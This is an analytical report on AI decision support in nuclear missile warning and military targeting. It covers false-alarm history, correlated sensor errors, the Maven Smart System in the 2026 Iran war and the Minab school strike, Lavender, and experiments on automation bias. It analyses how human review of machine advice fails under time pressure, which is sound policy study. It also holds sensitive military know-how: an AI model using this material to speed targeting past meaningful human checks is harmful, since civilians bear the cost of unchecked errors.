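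Peck presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where operators have to ration interceptors, and does not connect it with a president's launch decision. But its use may not stay limited to missile defence. Saltini and colleagues point out that many NC3 systems serve both nuclear and conventional missions, and workshop participants worried that models built for one purpose would gradually be used for another.

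### The case for more time

In the debate that Breaking Defense covered, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that AI could "expand the decision space". The longer officers take to work out what is happening, the less time they have to decide what to do. She said the United States should let a computer recognise the pattern and calculate the flight path if it can do so sooner.

In academic work, Hays expects AI-driven data fusion to detect missiles earlier and with fewer false alarms, which would help against manoeuvring weapons that are hard to track.

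In his best-known example, which concerns planning, Cotton said in November 2024 that if a president asked for an option that was not on the list, he would like to respond in "a couple of minutes" instead of a couple of hours. Correll has pointed to the period before any launch. He said AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, which gives intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders.

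Correll's saving could be by far the largest of these. If an agency noticed a day earlier that an enemy was preparing its missiles, leaders would have an extra day to decide, while faster processing after a launch could add only a few minutes. But early signs are more ambiguous, since an army may move its missiles for an exercise. A day's notice also gives a president time to consider striking first.

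Once missiles are in the air, AI can save only a limited amount of time. On Blair's timeline, three minutes pass between detection and the first assessment, so software that assessed the data instantly would save three minutes at that step. It would probably save less, because some of the delay comes from waiting for data on the missile's flight, which faster software can't shorten. A large missile's engines burn for several minutes, and satellites can estimate its destination only roughly until the burn is nearly over. Radars can't detect the missile until it rises above their horizon.

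Neither Mineiro nor Cotton estimated how many minutes AI would save in a missile attack. Their argument is a reasonable inference from how fast computers process data, but no published trial supports it.

### Three saved minutes

Suppose AI saved the full three minutes and officers reached the president that much sooner. The table uses Blair's timeline to compare what could happen to the saved time. All times except the consultation time are minutes after a Russian launch.

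| Use of the saved minutes | Briefing ends | President must decide by | Minutes for consultation | Last US land-based missiles fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minutes saved | 10 | 17 | 7 | 27 |
| More consultation | 7 | 17 | 10 | 27 |
| Longer briefing on options | 10 | 17 | 7 | 27 |
| Faster launch | 7 | 14 | 7 | 24 |

With ten minutes for consultation and 30 seconds for each speaker, including the president, a president could ask three advisers five questions instead of three. A president who wanted to hear from all eleven advisers would still have time for only one question, because two rounds would take twelve minutes. The gain is greater if the window is shorter to begin with. By NTI's estimate, the president has at most three minutes, which is too short for a full round with all eleven, but three more minutes would allow one. Officers could also use the extra time to find advisers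 whom the first call had missed.

If the president spends the extra minutes hearing about options, the briefing grows from one minute to four. The president learns more about the choices, but still from the same officer. If software helped draft new options during that time, its designers would also gain some effective authority, because nobody on the call would have long to check its output.

A faster launch gives the president no more time, but it does give the missile force a margin of safety. On Blair's timeline, the last American missiles leave their silos at about the time the first Russian warheads may land, so a planner who must get every missile out in time has good reason to want those three minutes.

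A government may never openly choose between using the extra time for consultation and launching sooner. If the rehearsed procedure still requires a decision seven minutes after the briefing, a quicker warning leads only to a quicker launch. To protect the time for consultation, the government would have to write a later deadline into the procedure and practise using it. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop feared that rapid analysis could encourage rapid decisions and leave leaders with even less time than before.

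The extra minutes would also come when the evidence is weakest. If the briefing ended at minute seven, ground-based radars could not confirm the attack for about another three minutes. The extra time would help a president who used it to wait for the radars, but it might hurt one who felt obliged to act on the first report.

### When rivals speed up too

The main counterargument is that rivals will adopt the same tools, and each side will then use the time it saves to stay ahead of the other. Statements by American commanders give this some support. In the speech that announced the decision-support tools, Cotton said that Strategic Command must keep its advantage over adversaries through "faster and better decisions". He added that the adversaries were advancing too, so the United States had to extend its lead. Correll has said that the first country to make full and responsible use of AI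 in areas such as sensing, planning and command will have a "profound, possibly existential advantage". If speed matters because it puts a country ahead, a leader who uses the saved minutes for discussion gives up part of that lead.

The clearest evidence that a rival is getting faster concerns China. According to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a land-based missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and an alert can reach a command center within three to four minutes. That is about as fast as the first American assessment on Blair's timeline. In written testimony to a House subcommittee in April, Gebara (2026), an Air Force general responsible for nuclear policy, included an assessment that China is shifting toward launch on warning and noted that it has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos.

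This evidence comes from the American military, and it does not show that AI made China faster or that China was reacting to American software. China is building its first missile warning system. Without one, Chinese leaders would have had to absorb a first strike before responding. With one, they can launch before the warheads land, but only if they decide within minutes. Better warning can therefore create a deadline that leaders did not face before.

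A rival's software cannot make its missiles fly faster, so once they are in the air, the rival's analysts cannot offset any time that American analysts save. New missiles that are faster or harder to detect do leave less time to respond, but they would do so whether or not the United States used AI.

The counterargument is stronger for the period before a launch, when each government is trying to interpret the other's moves. Suppose two governments in a crisis each take an hour to analyse the other's last move and another hour to discuss a reply. If both use software to cut the analysis to ten minutes, replies come every 70 minutes instead of every two hours, but each government still has an hour for discussion. Leaders lose time to think only if they also shorten the discussion because they want to move first or fear that the other side will.

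Participants in the workshop warned that governments might assume, out of fear, that a rival had connected its warning sensors to an automatic launch system. Even if the assumption were wrong, a leader who believed it would have little reason to spend an hour talking.

### Four false alarms

A faster warning is useful only if it is true. Past false alarms had different causes, and officers discovered the errors in different ways.

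On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning computers. Senior officers held an emergency conference, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alarm after about six minutes.

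The following June, a faulty computer chip worth less than a dollar put false numbers of incoming missiles into the messages that NORAD sent to other command centers. Bomber crews started their engines. The numbers kept changing and differed between centers, and the sensors again detected no missiles. Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, recounted that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was told one night that 2,200 missiles were coming. He was about to telephone President Carter when he learned in another call that it was a mistake. Accounts differ on whether these calls came in 1979 or 1980.

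In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported five American missiles because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov, the duty officer, could not wait for radar confirmation, which would have taken many more minutes. He distrusted the new system and reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, so he told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later said he had thought the odds that it was real were about even. His judgment alone stopped the alarm at his level, but a launch would have required decisions by people above him.

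On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who consulted his military leaders with his nuclear briefcase at hand. Several minutes of tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that Russia came close to launching anything.

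These alarms ended safely because of the information available, not the number of people involved. In 1979, many officers in three command centers saw the same false attack, and more officers would have seen it too. They needed information that did not pass through the faulty computers. Petrov had almost nobody to consult, but he had a reason to doubt his instruments. In 1995, a few more minutes of data showed that there was no attack.

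AI might have helped with some of these errors. A program that matched rocket launches against published notices could have identified the Norwegian rocket immediately. One trained on reflections from clouds might have rejected the Soviet satellite data, but engineers could have trained it to do so only after learning that such reflections were a problem. In 1979 and 1980, the American sensors worked correctly. The errors arose in the systems between the sensors and the screens, where AI for sensor fusion would add another system.

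### What two agreeing sensors prove

American rules require confirmation from two independent sources because one sensor can easily be wrong about a very rare event. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the value of this confirmation depends on the sources being independent.

Suppose that the odds that an alarm is a real attack are 1 to 10,000 before anyone considers what the sensors show. A satellite then reports missiles. If it is 100 times as likely to make such a report during an attack as at other times, its report multiplies the odds by 100, to 1 to 100. A radar of the same quality then reports missiles too. If its errors have nothing to do with the satellite's, the odds rise by another factor of 100:

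1/10,000 × 100 × 100 = 1

Two good sensors now agree, but the warning is still as likely to be false as true, because real attacks are so rare.

Now suppose that one fault can mislead both sensors, which is a common-cause error. When the satellite gives a false alarm, the radar gives one as well half of the time. In a real attack, the radar would almost certainly report missiles. Its report is therefore only about twice as likely in an attack as in a false alarm, and it multiplies the odds by 2 instead of 100. The joint factor is 200:

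1/10,000 × 100 × 2 = 1/50

The probability of a real attack is then about 2 percent instead of 50, although the screens look the same in both cases.

Satellites and radars rarely fail for the same reason, but a program that reads both feeds can introduce an error that affects both. If a software error makes it interpret harmless data from each as missiles, the operators see two confirmations that come from one mistake. A program can also combine two good feeds badly. If its designers wrongly assumed that the sensors were independent, it could display 50 percent confidence in an attack when the correct figure was 2 percent.

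By the same reasoning, AI could make warnings better. Suppose that a separate program recognised nine out of ten of the shared faults and never dismissed a real attack. The joint factor would rise from 200 to 2,000, and the odds that an attack was real would rise from 1:50 to 1:5. This benefit depends on the checking program being separate from the one that raises the alarm.

Fusion can also reduce the number of independent judgments the president receives. If the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command both read the same score from the same program, the president hears two commanders agree but receives only one assessment. Authority is then more concentrated, even though the same people are on the call.

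Neuman wants a human in the loop to check that the data are right, because AI is only as good as its data. That person would need to see the satellite and radar data separately, as the officers did in 1979, because from a combined score alone they could not tell whether it came from two sources or one.

For some attacks, AI would have data from only one kind of sensor and nothing to combine it with. Hays notes that the United States closed its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia, which left it more exposed to missiles from that direction. If only satellites could see an attack, the odds in the example would stop at 1 to 100. In that case, a new radar would increase confidence more than any software.

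International tension also changes the result. If a crisis raised the starting odds of an attack to 1 to 100, warnings from two independent sensors would make a real attack 100 times as likely as a false alarm. Warnings from two sensors with a shared fault would still make an attack twice as likely as a false alarm, so the same faulty evidence that a president could dismiss in a quiet month would look convincing. A president who does not know that the program's score already includes political tension may also count the crisis twice.

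### Testing without attacks

In a real system, engineers would have to measure the factors that the example assumed. They can learn a good deal about false alarms from ordinary days, when every report of an attack is wrong. They can also practise detecting single launches, because countries regularly test missiles and put satellites into orbit. But they have no recordings of a large nuclear attack, with hundreds of missiles, decoys, jamming and damaged sensors. To be 95 percent confident that a program misses fewer than 1 percent of such attacks, they would need to test it on about 300 examples without a miss.

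Paul Scharre, who argued against Mineiro in the Breaking Defense debate, made this his main objection. "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" he asked. He thought the most insidious danger was a program that worked well in peacetime for years, so that people came to trust it, and then failed in a crisis unlike anything in its training data. He also said AI systems are terrible at adapting to novelty. Newer models deal with unfamiliar problems much better than those of January 2025, but the test cases are still missing.

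Engineers can fill part of the gap by simulating thousands of attacks and checking whether a program recognises them. But these tests would show only that the program can recognise attacks as its designers imagine them. Engineers also have to keep simulated attacks out of the live system, where the exercise data ended up in 1979.

Since testing cannot settle the matter beforehand, people would have to check the program's output during the crisis. Workshop participants worried less about AI results that people could verify without time pressure than about results meant for a rapid decision. In missile warning, checking uses up the time the software was supposed to save. Officers needed about six minutes to determine that the 1979 alarm was false, twice as long as an instant assessment could save on Blair's timeline.

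## AI in targeting and the number of people who decide

Armed forces already use AI to help choose targets in conventional wars. The best-documented tool is the Maven Smart System, which American forces use to find targets, plan strikes and assess the damage.

The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone video for objects. The podcast conversation *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions one case in which five people watched drone footage all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson is a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about the project. Google worked on the project first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir took over and is now the main contractor. By September 2026, more than 100,000 military personnel used the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel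 use Maven Smart System*).

### One targeting cycle

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes how several offices share the work of American targeting. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of buildings such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets to available munitions, and a lawyer tells the commander what consequences each strike would have. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff write the orders for the attacking units.

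The table shows how one target moves through this process. Its sources are Defense One, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Data in | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Authorise new feeds and maintain the intelligence databases |
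| Detection | Draws a box around objects that look like possible targets | Analysts confirm or correct the labels |
| Nomination | Compares detections with other intelligence and proposes targets | Analysts and commanders choose among them |
| Matching to a weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack | A weaponeer or operator picks one |
| Legal review | No role in the CSIS or Defense One accounts | A lawyer advises the commander |
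| Approval | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander accepts or rejects it |
| Strike | Passes on the order and shows video of the result | Crews fire, and analysts assess the damage |

Pentagon policy requires people to select every target, but the software's rankings affect what they consider first. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, operators compare weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. If the rankings also included the number of civilians living near the target, a different weapon might be at the top.

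Much of the time Maven saves was previously spent on work that required little judgment. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, an analyst could study each target for about 33 times as long, or study about 33 times as many targets no more carefully than before.

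### Twenty people and two thousand

The most quoted figure about Maven comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system. According to Probasco, the corps, with "roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war that began in 2003. The Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

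*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the claim that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. In Probasco's comparison, however, the factor of 100 is the difference in staff between two cells that perform about equally well.

Even in the original wording, the two figures may not be comparable. The 20 people worked inside the cell, while the 2,000 may include many who supported the Iraq cell from outside. The 20 also had outside support. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and soldiers worked with the developers to improve an algorithm after noticing that changing weather had made it less accurate. The corps was also shooting at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell was fighting a war.

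Whether the smaller staff concentrates authority depends on what the other people did. Some of the old work was moving information between separate systems, and removing it takes away no one's judgment. But anyone who handles a file may notice a mistake in it. Suppose each of 2,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spotting a mistaken target. The chance that at least one of them will spot it is about 86 percent. With 20 people, that chance is about 2 percent. If the software shows each of the 20 the whole file, and this raises each person's chance to 5 percent, the chance that at least one will spot the mistake is about 64 percent.

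This calculation assumes that people miss things independently. If all 20 rely on the same wrong database entry, they may all miss the mistake.

### The 2026 war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a total of 13,000 after a month, an average of more than 400 a day. Al-Monitor (2026) reports a similar pace of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks.

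*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. He also said that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to RTÉ.

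Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Accounts of Claude's role vary. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps people operate Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the combined system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Both accounts can be true if other parts of Maven produced the suggestions and Claude helped people work through them.

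The tenfold increase is weak evidence of what AI alone achieved. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, and how many targets a force can hit in a day also depends on how many aircraft and missiles it has available and how much it planned before the war.

### Minutes per target

A simple formula shows how the pace of strikes limits human review:

minutes per check = (reviewers × minutes each works) ÷ (targets × checks per target)

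The government has not published how many people reviewed targets in Iran. The table uses an assumed 20 people, the size of the exercise cell, each working 12 hours a day. According to Probasco, army leaders want units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. The last row uses that goal, with all 20 people working the full hour.

| Pace | One person checks each target | Three people each check every target |
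|---|---|---|
| 400 targets a day | 36 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 1,000 targets a day | 14 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 decisions an hour | 72 seconds | 24 seconds |

A government that wanted three people to each spend an hour reviewing every target would need 250 reviewers for 1,000 targets a day, or it could attack fewer targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, said that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

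The figures are most relevant to targets found during the fighting, such as moving missile launchers. Staff can review fixed targets, such as bases, long before a war. If the same 20 people spent 60 days on a list of 1,000 fixed targets, they would have more than 14 hours for each. But a building's use can change after the review.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to Egypt Independent. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. The United States has not officially accepted responsibility, but Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

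The building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but a wall had separated the two since sometime between 2013 and 2016. American databases still listed it as a military site. In 2019 an analyst flagged the changes, but nobody saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that The Decoder summarises.

Reports disagree about how much AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer, reported in March 2026 that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause. By September, Bloomberg was reporting that an unreleased Pentagon review blamed old intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*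 (Erfan, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In late October, the inquiry was still unpublished, and David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Defense One argues that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check it, which may be true of the final review but cannot explain why the analyst's note went unread for more than six years. An official told Egypt Independent's source that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes, so many people may have had a chance to stop the strike. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains why they might not have. Reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the building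 was military unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Because they relied on the same old database entry, one reviewer's agreement with another was little extra evidence that the entry was correct.

By then the Pentagon had removed many of the people whose job was to look for such mistakes. It ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the team at Central Command, which runs the war, shrank from ten people to one. These specialists could not approve a strike, but they had effective authority if commanders listened to them. Cutting the team therefore concentrated authority, even though the same people still signed the orders.

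After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information, which matters because the school had a website and was active on social media. If these checks use information from outside the faulty database, they could catch errors that human reviewers share. Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself.

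There is little evidence that AI has made American targeting more careful overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Project Maven's AI had reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths after the AI was introduced does not prove that the software caused the increase, since the fighting or the rules for it may also have changed.

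### Lavender and Gospel

Israel used two decision-support systems, Lavender and Gospel, in its war in Gaza to search large databases of suspected fighters and recommend targets. According to the first press accounts, Lavender produced names and human operators had seconds to decide on each strike. If each decision took 20 seconds, one operator could approve 180 strikes in an hour. That operator would formally be in the loop, but the software would have nearly all the effective authority.

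Kahn and colleagues think these accounts were probably wrong. Citing later reporting from 2024, they write that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted as part of the army's rules of engagement (its standing instructions on when troops may use force).

This version gives the software less blame and senior commanders more. Suppose a program flags 1,000 men as fighters, and a commander accepts any identification that is at least 90 percent certain. If the program's estimates are accurate, up to 100 of the men may not be fighters. Raising the threshold to 95 percent would cut that number to at most 50, though the program would also flag fewer real fighters. The commander sets this threshold once, and it applies to every name on the list.

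A longer review might not help. An operator could spend an hour on a man with a score of 91 percent, find nothing new and still approve the strike, because the rules allow it. Both accounts could also be true of different operators, since a commander who accepts a high error rate has less reason to insist on slow checks.

### Rules that decide in advance

The acceptable error level can vary with the place as well as the target. Manson describes an argument she has heard about a possible war with China. Commanders would declare an area of sea to be enemy waters and give civilian ships time to leave. They might then use an algorithm there that detects vessels but cannot identify them. The officer who draws the boundary would therefore largely decide which vessels are attacked. If 95 of 100 vessels in the area are hostile, attacking every detected vessel means attacking five that are not. If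 a fishing fleet stays behind and only 50 are hostile, the same algorithm leads to 50 mistaken attacks.

Governments can also change who needs to approve a strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), citing more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, reports that the Trump administration lowered the rank at which officers could authorise lethal force and widened the categories of people or things they could target. As with predelegation of nuclear weapons, more officers could then order an attack, but fewer people above them had to agree to it.

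Definitions can also hide a transfer of authority. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an American targeting cell in Europe used Maven to find Russian forces and told the Ukrainians where they were. To stay within the law, the Americans called these locations "points of information", a category just short of the legal definition of a target. The Ukrainians had the formal authority to decide whether to fire, and sometimes did so seconds after the Americans had found the forces. But they could attack only what they knew about, and much of what they knew was what the Americans chose to tell them.

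### Up to the general or down to the captain

Palantir promises users a "live, synchronized view" of the battlefield in its documentation. Senior leaders can use such a view to intervene in small actions that they would once have read about afterwards. Leaders intervened in this way before AI. During the Vietnam War, Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers approved individual bombing targets in North Vietnam at lunch meetings.

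In Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, a superior who learns more leaves fewer decisions to subordinates. If a captain learns the facts 50 percent of the time and a distant general learns them 20 percent of the time, the captain decides 40 percent of cases. If live video raises the general's figure to 60 percent, the captain decides only 20 percent.

But the shared picture moves authority up to senior leaders only for the strikes they follow, and the pace of the war pushes the other decisions down the chain of command. At 400 strikes a day, a general who examines ten leaves 390 to other people. Someone must also choose which ten the general sees. If software ranks the strikes, its designers influence which ones senior leaders consider.

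Many Western armies teach the opposite approach, mission command. A senior officer sets the aim and the limits, and the commander on the spot decides how to achieve it. The practice assumes that local commanders know things headquarters does not. Maven weakens this assumption by showing headquarters more, but it also gives junior units information they used to lack. Probasco writes that without the software, the army teams that coordinate artillery and air strikes lack easy access to satellite data.

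Junior units have begun to adapt the software themselves. According to DefenseScoop, an intelligence battalion of the 82nd Airborne Division built its own AI tools in Maven, and its leaders say the tools reduce staff work. The tools collect data on matters such as personnel and equipment, so they show local initiative but don't show that captains are ordering more strikes alone. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) describes a tool that comes closer to the decision to attack. A general or colonel who can get options that fast needs a planning staff less.

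Maven can serve either style of command, because it can show people different data and controls depending on their role. The settings can let only a general approve a strike, so that a captain with a clear view of the target still has to wait, or they can let the captain approve it, in which case the general may learn of the attack from the map. Waiting is risky if the enemy can jam communications. A unit that has always depended on remote approval might fail to act when it is cut off, as the police did at the Heizel stadium when they could not reach their commander.

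Kahn and colleagues list China, the United States and Russia among the powers experimenting with decision support in their command structures to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. In Chinese units, a political officer traditionally shares command with the military commander. If software left only seconds to decide, one of them could have to act without the other. The software could also send a live picture to both of them and to their superiors in Beijing, making it easier for the Communist Party to supervise small decisions.

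### The supplier's terms

Some limits on military AI come from companies outside the chain of command. According to CSIS, the Pentagon had accepted terms from Anthropic that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that a renegotiated contract drop these restrictions and allow "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which obliged defense contractors to remove Claude from their work for the military, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

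Terms like these increase the number of people whose agreement affects military decisions, but only for whole categories of use. Anthropic's terms did not give it a vote on any particular strike in Iran. Critics can object that voters did not choose a company's managers and cannot remove them. But a company's refusal to sell a product for one purpose does not stop a government from finding another supplier or building its own.

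A supplier's refusal constrains the government less when the government has more alternatives. If each company has a 50 percent chance of refusing a certain use, the chance that every supplier refuses falls from 50 percent with one supplier to about 6 percent with four that decide independently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that the department had depended on one AI vendor and would never do so again. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks. By September 2026, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

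Palantir would be harder to replace than the maker of one model. The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*), and Manson reports that every American combatant command has it. The Pentagon made it a permanent budget programme in 2026. Moving information between many systems was tedious for analysts, but they could notice when two systems disagreed. When every command uses the same platform, a poor ranking rule or a wrong default setting can affect all of them at once, and Palantir's engineers are among the people who can change such rules and settings.

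## How people use machine advice when time is short

The officers who approved American strikes in Iran could, in principle, reject any target that Maven proposed. That right protects people only if officers can tell good advice from bad in the time they have. Psychologists have studied how people treat machine advice since the 1990s, often in aviation, medicine and baggage screening. They have found that some people trust the machine too much (automation bias), while others reject its output even when following it would give better results (algorithm aversion).

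### False alerts and missing alerts

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice without checking it, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In missile warning, passing on a false alert would be an error of commission, and overlooking a real launch because the software had filtered out the signal would be an error of omission.

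Requiring human approval does not prevent omissions, because when software misses an attack, there is nothing to approve. People can even do worse with software that misses things than with no software. The 2017 paper *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs using software that was supposed to warn them about mistakes. When it failed to warn them, they missed 28.7 percent more mistakes than when they worked without it.

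The same experiment shows why people use such software anyway. Correct software cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, while incorrect software raised them by 86.6 percent. If people working alone would make 100 errors, they would make about 41 with correct software and about 187 with incorrect software. If the software was wrong in one case out of ten, they would make about 56 errors, still far fewer than without it. By this arithmetic, the software would do more harm than good only if it was wrong in more than about 40 percent of cases.

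An accurate machine can reduce the total number of mistakes while making its own mistakes harder to catch. Checking takes effort, and someone who checks a very accurate machine almost never finds an error. In 1,000 outputs, a machine that is 90 percent accurate makes 100 errors, while one that is 99 percent accurate makes ten. A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Even if people caught half of the less accurate machine's errors and none of the other's, 50 errors would get through with the first machine and only ten with the second, though people would not be expecting those ten.

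Expertise only partly protects people from wrong machine advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 percent to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 percent to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. That error rate in the suggestions is far higher than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures do not carry over directly to practice.

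Older medical research found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 review which found that doctors gave up a correct judgment for a machine's wrong one at rates of 6 to 11 percent. It also cites a pooled estimate that wrong advice made a wrong clinical decision 26 percent more likely. That research mostly concerned conventional software, which gave doctors less reason to defer than a modern AI system might.

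### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias with a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants gave a first answer, then usually saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

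Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. On this view, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot have learned when to doubt it.

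However, changing an answer is the right response when the first answer was wrong and the advice was correct. The results for people who had done badly in practice rounds are better evidence. Among them, those with more background in AI used its advice accurately nearly 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for those with the least. But the figures for the best-informed people rest on a small group. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale that runs to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

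If the pattern holds for officials, a minister who has attended a few briefings on AI might defer to it more than a minister who has never used it. People who performed well in practice relied on advice less, which suggests that experience with the task matters as well as knowledge of the machine.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft. In the easier rounds, they could still check the advice against the plane's visible features.

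The cadets changed their answer to match wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. These percentages look low partly because Kahn and colleagues divided by all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct. This follows from the trial counts. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, 1,180 in total, and received AI advice in about 44 percent of them. That gives about 519 trials, close to the 516 that the researchers used.

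| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed to the wrong answer, as a share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Same, as a share of trials in which the advice was wrong (modelled) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Same, as a share of trials in which the advice was wrong and the first answer right (rough calculation) | About 11% | About 35% |

The last row matters most for judging whether a human is an effective safeguard, because it covers people who switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the machine's advice. The modelled rates appear to include people whose first answer was wrong and so matched the wrong advice. The rough calculation removes them by assuming that first answers were as accurate as in the practice rounds, where cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent.

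With two possible answers, 52 percent is hardly better than guessing. Many civilians may have followed the machine because they had little confidence in their own answers, which is reasonable. But the cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. The cadets also paid more attention to whether the adviser, human or AI, had been tested. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 percent when testing was still under way, while the civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases.

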